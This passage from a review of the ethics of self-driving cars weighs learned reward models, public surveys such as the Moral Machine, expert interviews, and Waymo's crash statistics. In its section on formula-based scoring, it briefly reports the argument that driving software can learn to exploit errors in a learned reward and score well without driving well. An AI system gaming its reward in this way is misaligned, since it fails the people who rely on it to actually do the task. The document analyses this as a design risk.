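The group's own data suggest that the software may have learned the raters' preferences badly. It never swerved left, although that was the correct answer in 100 of the 200 scenarios, so a program that always swerved left would have been correct more often. Someone who admires self-sacrifice has no obvious reason to prefer swerving right. The utilitarian answers also count only pedestrians, so sacrificing a passenger to spare them should usually agree with the rule. The group also found that the reward model had overfitted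 to noise in the raters' choices.

A score of 90.3% is impossible on the test, where each of the 40 cases counts for 2.5 percentage points, so the figure probably comes from the training curve. The utilitarian answer is the smallest of three numbers that the software already receives, and one line of ordinary code could find it every time.

Two raters can show very little about people in general. If only 40% of the public favoured self-sacrifice, two randomly chosen raters would still both favour it 16% of the time. Mbrice and colleagues accept that their finding applies only to this pair. With 40 test cases, the 42.5% also has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

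Asking raters for their reasons would help, because a preference alone doesn't show which reason a rater had in mind. The group mentions both self-sacrifice and a bias toward inaction as explanations, and these can favour opposite actions. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method in which people label the reasons for each choice and the reward model learns to predict the reasons as well as the choices.

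### Checking plans against people's reasons

Another kind of checker scores a plan by how well it serves the people affected. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) proposes monitoring this score and replanning when it drops too low, without changing the planner. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) then compares the new plans.

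They simulated a single scene. A car is behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a road where solid lines forbid overtaking, and nobody is coming the other way. A policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants room and dislikes having a car behind her for long. When the score fell below 0.7, the software considered four plans: overtaking with a small, medium or large gap, or staying behind. The score of a plan $T$ is

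$$S(T) = B(w)\sum_i w_i F_i(T)$$

where $F_i$ is how well the plan satisfies person $i$, from 0 to 1, and $w_i$ is that person's weight. $B$ is a "balance" term, which falls as the weights become less equal.

When the weights were equal, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest, but small changes in the weights could change which plan scored highest. Suryana and colleagues don't recommend breaking the law on this basis. They present the score as a way to expose such tensions and suggest regulators could use it without access to a manufacturer's code.

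The result depends heavily on constants that are easy to overlook. Each kind of dissatisfaction grows at the same rate, 0.2 per metre or per second. At any moment, being one metre too close to the cyclist therefore lowers her satisfaction as much as one extra second of being followed. Either reduces it by 18%, while ten extra seconds reduce it by 86%. Few cyclists would agree to this equivalence, which gives a quick, close pass a large advantage over waiting.

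The balance term doesn't protect anyone from a bad choice of weights either. It depends only on the weights, so it multiplies the scores of all four plans by the same number and doesn't change their ranking. If one person's weight is zero, every score becomes zero and the method can't choose between the plans.

### Where the choice of principle goes

Engineers who train a car on human behaviour still have to choose a moral principle. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) point out that "values" can mean what people happen to prefer or principles that someone can reasonably defend, and that we learn about the two in different ways. Recordings of traffic are evidence of what drivers do, and many drivers in Maierhofer and colleagues' recordings followed too closely. A car that copied them would also follow too closely unless engineers removed those examples, and they would need a rule to decide which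 examples are bad.

Human feedback raises the same question about raters. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of methods for refining learned drivers, concludes that the results depend on which pairs of trajectories people compare and how well the comparisons reflect real preferences. If no pair contrasts passing a cyclist widely with passing closely, the car learns nothing from the raters about that choice. In some methods, an AI model generates the preferences, which saves labour but lets the model's makers influence the values the car learns. Others adapt the car to its owner's habits, without input from the cyclists it passes.

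Engineers can score the car with a formula instead of a learned reward. *LaViPlan* (2025) reports the argument that software can learn to exploit errors in a learned reward and score well without driving well. Its own formula measures how far the planned path lies from a reference path. This distance is easy to verify, but using it as the score makes the reference driver the moral standard.

If a car uses a cost function, a regulator can ask for the number that sets how much weight it gives to cyclists. A driving system trained on recordings has no such number, so the regulator would have to simulate the car between a cyclist and a truck thousands of times and measure which way it moves.

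## Testing the rule against public judgement and road data

A regulator can measure how a car divides risk by simulating it thousands of times, but still has to decide whether that division is acceptable. Surveys can show which rules people say they would accept, and crash records can show how many people the cars injure compared with human drivers. Neither can prove that a rule is right, because people may approve of an unfair rule, and a fleet that follows an unfair rule may still be safe.

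### What people approve of and what they would buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys about cars that had to kill either their own passenger or some pedestrians. The surveys were run in 2015 with 1,928 participants in the United States. According to Science News, participants tended to oppose killing the passenger to spare a single pedestrian but became much more willing as more pedestrians were at risk. When ten would otherwise die, about three-quarters thought the car should sacrifice its passenger. People still held this view when they imagined themselves in the car with a colleague, a relative or their own child.

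However, the Association for Psychological Science's *The Moral Science Behind Self-Driving Cars* describes them as reluctant to use a car that might be programmed to kill them. On a scale from 0 to 100, their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without regulation and 21 if the government required it to minimise casualties. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because everyone would be safer if all cars minimised harm, but each buyer would be safer still in a car that put its passengers first.

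These answers are weak evidence about what people will buy, since hardly anyone in 2015 had ridden in a driverless car. The dilemma may also matter less for taxis, whose passengers choose a company and a price but not a crash setting.

The largest survey is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a car with failed brakes should kill. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories for *The Moral Machine experiment*. Each visitor saw 13 random dilemmas, each with two possible outcomes that differed in at least two of nine factors. The researchers used the combined answers to estimate how much each factor changed a character's probability of being spared.

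| Preference | Difference in probability |
|---|---|
| People over pets | 0.58 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 |
| Young over old | 0.49 |
| People crossing legally over jaywalkers | 0.35 |
| High social status over low | 0.35 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.16 |
| Women over men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 |

If one of two groups must die, a difference of 0.51 means people spared the larger group about 75% of the time. A difference of 0.06 means they favoured staying on course only about 53% of the time.

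People in a group of mostly East Asian countries gave much less weight to youth, and people in more unequal countries favoured high status more strongly. There were so many answers that chance hardly affects these estimates, but the sample is not representative because participants chose to visit the website, and collecting more answers in the same way would not correct this.

### An option to treat people equally

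The Moral Machine gave visitors no way to say that a car should ignore gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested what people choose when they have that option. In their first study, 2,352 people in the United States and Britain answered general questions about how to program cars. About half, selected at random, had only two answers to choose from, such as killing men to save women or the reverse. The rest could also choose to "treat the lives of men and women equally".

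This third answer did not mention killing, so it may have implied that nobody would die. A second study with 843 Americans therefore reworded it as deciding "who to kill and who to save" without considering the characteristic in question.

| Question | Answer when forced to choose | Chose equal treatment, first wording | Chose equal treatment, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men or women | 87.7% save women | 97.9% | 92.6% |
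| Children or elderly people | 96.1% save children | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| More people or fewer | 99.6% save more | 39.7% | 17.9% |

Most people who favour women in a forced choice therefore don't want cars to consider gender at all. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 participants preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, over one that also considered age, gender and status.

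The last figure in the table is disputed. In their 2025 book, Paulo and Kirchmair report that 81.6% of participants in the second study still wanted to save more lives and 17.9% chose equal treatment. They regard the preference for protecting the larger group as perhaps their most important finding. Hölzer checked the supplementary data and found the opposite, with 81.6% choosing equal treatment, which would undermine that finding.

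Hölzer read the table as printed, but it accidentally reverses the numbers for this question. In fact, 81.6% preferred to save more lives, not 17.9%. Bigman confirmed the error to Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, who report it in a note in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (2024). The main text of Bigman and Gray's article also fits the correction. It describes lawfulness as the only substantial departure from the first study, where 60.0% wanted to save more lives. A fall to 17.9% would have been another obvious departure.

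Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020) that answers about equality depend heavily on wording. "Treat equally" sounds attractive, but someone could describe the same policy as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. They pointed out that the second wording had already reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

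They also had their own unpublished data from sliders that visitors could adjust after the 13 dilemmas. Each factor had a slider, and the middle position meant equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, preferences for saving humans, more lives, younger people and legal pedestrians remained strong. The middle was the most common choice for gender, fitness, swerving, and pedestrians versus passengers. Social status was the only factor with a clear gap between the dilemmas and the sliders, since people favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but chose equality on the slider.

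The slider results may understate support for equality. Each slider started near the preference that the visitor's earlier answers implied, and Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suspect that people were reluctant to contradict themselves.

"Equal treatment" also doesn't determine what a car should do. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) separates impartiality, which means ignoring personal characteristics, from the rule then used to decide what the car does. A car can be impartial by staying on course, choosing at random or alternating between the groups. The study offered 102 participants each of these rules in dilemmas about age, gender and status. Participants chose the impartial option 76% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant random choice and 61% when it meant alternating.

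Support also varied by characteristic, at 90% for gender, 74% for status and only 41% for age. The age result contradicts Bigman and Gray's, perhaps because the wording differed. It is therefore unclear whether the public would let cars favour children, although German law already forbids it. The study only tested choices between one person and one other, so its support for staying on course does not extend to a car that could save three people by swerving.

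### Questions about risk

Lane position and following distance divide small risks among road users, and people may judge such risks differently from certain deaths. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) showed a self-driving car between two other road users to 1,807 people in Germany, a sample representative by age, gender and federal state. Each participant chose one of 99 positions for the car. A collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved, and it was least likely with the car in the middle position.

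Participants gave more room to the vehicle with more people in it, even though this raised the overall chance of a collision. With five people on one side and one on the other, the fitted line puts an empty self-driving car about 11 steps from the middle. When participants imagined themselves as its passenger, they moved it by a similar amount, which increased their own risk. In a follow-up with 108 people, 92% knew the middle was safest for them, so confusion probably doesn't explain the result.

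It is less clear that the participants were minimising expected deaths. If the chance of hitting a vehicle falls exponentially with distance, at a rate of $\lambda$ per step, the position with the fewest expected deaths for an empty car between $n_1$ and $n_2$ people is

$$x = \frac{\ln(n_1/n_2)}{2\lambda}$$

steps from the middle. For five people against one, 11 steps is the right shift only if the chance of a collision doubles about every 9.5 steps. With a steeper curve, the participants moved too far. Their answers show that numbers matter to them, but not that they would accept a utilitarian planner's exact trade-offs.

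Cyclists received slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but the difference could be due to chance. Because every collision was fatal to all involved, the study also could not test whether people would protect cyclists for being more vulnerable.

The willingness to accept personal risk seems to conflict with the social dilemma. Krügel and Uhl suggest that people are more generous when they will probably survive, just as someone may enter a burning building to save a child if they have a good chance of getting out. But participants only imagined the risk, and Krügel and Uhl propose repeating the study with participants who lose money when "their" car crashes. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (De Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) reports four experiments in which most participants programmed their car to save five pedestrians rather than its driver, but the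 choice again depended on the risk of injury to those involved.

### What experts say

The people who build and regulate these cars disagree too. For *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 experts, including 33 who had worked directly on self-driving cars and three who worked for regulators. In one scenario, a car must hit one of two pedestrians. In another, a boulder falls in front of a car, which must either hit it and kill the occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. The interviewers then varied details, such as the number of people or who was breaking the law, to see what would change an expert's mind.

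Thirteen experts kept their original view in both scenarios, eight changed it in both, and eight changed it in only one. Eleven wavered without committing to a view, and six avoided the question. Some of the evasive answers were reasonable. For example, one expert objected that a car has more than two options and should distribute risk by several principles.

Seventeen experts cited the number of lives at stake, though some did so for practical reasons. One argued that a group's movements are harder to predict than one person's, so it is safer to steer away from the group. Ten put traffic rules first. Ten emphasised responsibility, and eight of these would not let the car kill the pedestrian on the pavement even to save several occupants, because the occupants had chosen to travel in the car. Five wanted to consider whether the victims were good people or valuable to society, which no current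 car could detect. Three put the occupant first, and one of them had heard from several companies that protecting the occupant was their highest priority.

Milford and colleagues recruited some experts through others and asked each expert different follow-up questions, so we should not read these numbers as percentages of the profession. The interviews are more useful for the experts' reasons. Two experts may agree that a car should avoid the group, one because more people would die and the other because groups are unpredictable, but they would then disagree about a group that is standing still.

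### Should public preferences shape the rule?

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) uses about 18 million Moral Machine choices by 1.3 million people to model how voters would decide new dilemmas, then combines their predicted votes into a decision. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that respondents may be expressing personal desires and prejudices, which the cars would reproduce. Goodall similarly complains in Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* that the public's answers included putting dogs ahead of criminals.

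The philosopher John Harris rejects the Moral Machine altogether. He compares it to trying to find out whether the world is flat by asking people what they would prefer, and thinks a quick choice in something like a computer game is no substitute for moral debate. He also argues that the law already limits such choices, citing the case in which an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder after they killed and ate their cabin boy to survive.

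Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair reply that a democracy can change its laws, so a conflict with existing law doesn't make a preference immoral. They add that the sailors acted in an emergency, whereas regulators can plan for accidents in advance. Philosophers can't simply replace the public, since studies have found that the order and wording of a question influence philosophers' intuitions too. But Paulo and colleagues don't think majorities should always win, because if 70% of a population were elderly and voted to save the elderly, the vote would mostly show which group was larger.

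Krügel and Uhl give public judgements more weight. They suggest training cars on the choices of a representative sample, partly because people answer before they know which side of a crash they will be on. But people who only cycle usually know they would be outside the car.

Paulo and Kirchmair's book takes a middle position by combining public opinion with moral theory. It adopts a method called Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice, in which policymakers revise their conclusions until opinion and theory fit together as well as possible. The method is meant to avoid the mistake, which Hölzer warns about, of treating how people judge as proof of how they ought to judge. When theory and opinion don't settle a question, Paulo and Kirchmair use human rights to decide it.

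Human rights give grounds for rejecting some public preferences. A rule that favours rich people over poor ones conflicts with their equal standing, however many people support it. Rights are less helpful when a car must choose between one person and three, because all four have a right to life. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suggest that a state's duty to protect life might require a car to save one of two people rather than let both die. But this doesn't show that the car may turn toward a bystander who was in no danger, which is the case people disagree about most.

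Public preferences seem most useful for choices that several defensible rules leave open, such as how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk. They are a poor reason to adopt a rule that burdens a minority. In either case, a regulator should test whether people give the same answer when the question is reworded.

### Crash rates of driverless taxis

Waymo publishes the most detailed record of driverless cars. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas. Waymo compares the number of crashes its taxis had, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas.

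| Crashes with an injury | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Involving cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Involving motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| All types | about 1,023 | about 182 | 82% |

Crashes with a serious injury or death were 95% less frequent. Waymo doesn't report a separate injury rate for occupants because it classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved. It explains that focusing on its own passengers could understate the effect on people outside. The nearest substitute is the rate at which airbags opened in the Waymo car, 0.05 times per million miles compared with 1.06 for human-driven cars. This suggests that severe impacts are rare for passengers, but it doesn't count their injuries. A taxi driving to its next customer may also be empty, so a crash would injure no one inside.

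The peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* covers the first 56.7 million miles and found no statistically significant increase in any of 11 crash types. According to Waymo's summary, injury crashes were 92% lower than the human benchmarks for pedestrians and 82% lower for both cyclists and motorcyclists, which is similar to the later figures.

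The comparison has some uncertainty because Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported to the police and raises the human figures to match. Without that adjustment, the overall reduction in injury crashes would still be large, at about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it doesn't show how the cars compare with careful drivers. Analysts also caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

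Comparisons between groups of road users rest on small counts. Between March and June 2026, injury crashes with motorcyclists rose from six to eight, which lowered the reduction from 84% to 82%. Motorcyclists appear to have benefited less than pedestrians, but the difference could be chance, because there were only eight crashes with motorcyclists and seven with pedestrians.

### Why a lower total can still be unfair

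Waymo's data give no sign that its cars became safer overall by endangering people outside them. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were involved in about 20% of the expected injury crashes but only 13% of Waymo's. That answers one serious worry about automation, but it doesn't show that the cars divide the remaining risk fairly. Suppose two fleets drive the same distance as a group of human drivers, with these invented numbers of injuries:

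| | Car occupants | Cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Fleet A | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Fleet B | 3 | 20 | 23 |

Fleet B has the lowest total, and both cyclists and car occupants are safer than they were among human drivers. But it injures twice as many cyclists as Fleet A, and 12 fewer car occupants. A utilitarian may prefer B, while someone concerned with fairness may prefer A. If only Fleet B existed, its crash record would show improvements for both groups, but not that another rule would have halved the injuries to cyclists.

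Broad categories can also hide a burden. Waymo's published groups don't separate children from adults, or drivers of small cars from drivers of large ones. Nearly half of its injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, where the reduction was only 48%. The published totals don't show which vehicle the injured people were in.

### Why crash data cannot identify the moral rule

A car that sees well and never gets tired will avoid most crashes under any sensible moral rule. Most of the difference in crash rates between Waymo and human drivers could therefore come from better attention, lower speeds or longer following distances rather than from the moral rule Waymo's planner follows.

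The crashes that do happen are consistent with several principles. Suppose a car brakes in its lane and hits a pedestrian. Its software may have calculated that swerving would do more harm, or a constraint may have barred it from entering the next lane. It may have learned from recordings that drivers usually brake, or it may have failed to detect that the next lane was empty. The crash report could be the same in all four cases.

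More driving data would help only slowly. Suppose two fleets are equally good at detecting people, but one follows a rule that leads to 10% more injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Waymo's cars had 24 such crashes in 271.3 million miles. At that rate, each fleet would have to drive about 9.5 billion miles before the difference reached twice its standard error. Even then, the data would show only that the fleets differed, not which rule each followed.

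A reviewer can learn more from the planner's log and from rerunning the software on altered situations. But if the software is a learned driver without a readable cost function, the reviewer may find a consistent pattern in the reruns without proving that the software contains any moral rule.

### What a reviewer should ask to see

- Risk and recorded injuries for each group, including children, disabled people, cyclists and the car's own passengers, with the distance driven and the uncertainty in each figure. The manufacturer should also run at least one alternative rule on the same traffic, so that the reviewer can see who would gain or lose.
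- The number of violations of each rule, how serious they were, and what outweighed the rule each time. A single total would count a wheel on the centre line the same as driving past a stopped school bus.
- The effect of changing each weight, injury value and risk limit, for example by a fifth in both directions. If a small change moves much of the risk from passengers to cyclists, the manufacturer should have to justify the value it chose.
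- The same results when predictions are wrong, such as when the car detects a child late, a cyclist swerves unexpectedly or the driver behind fails to brake. These tests should use the error rates measured for each group, since detectors miss children more often than adults.
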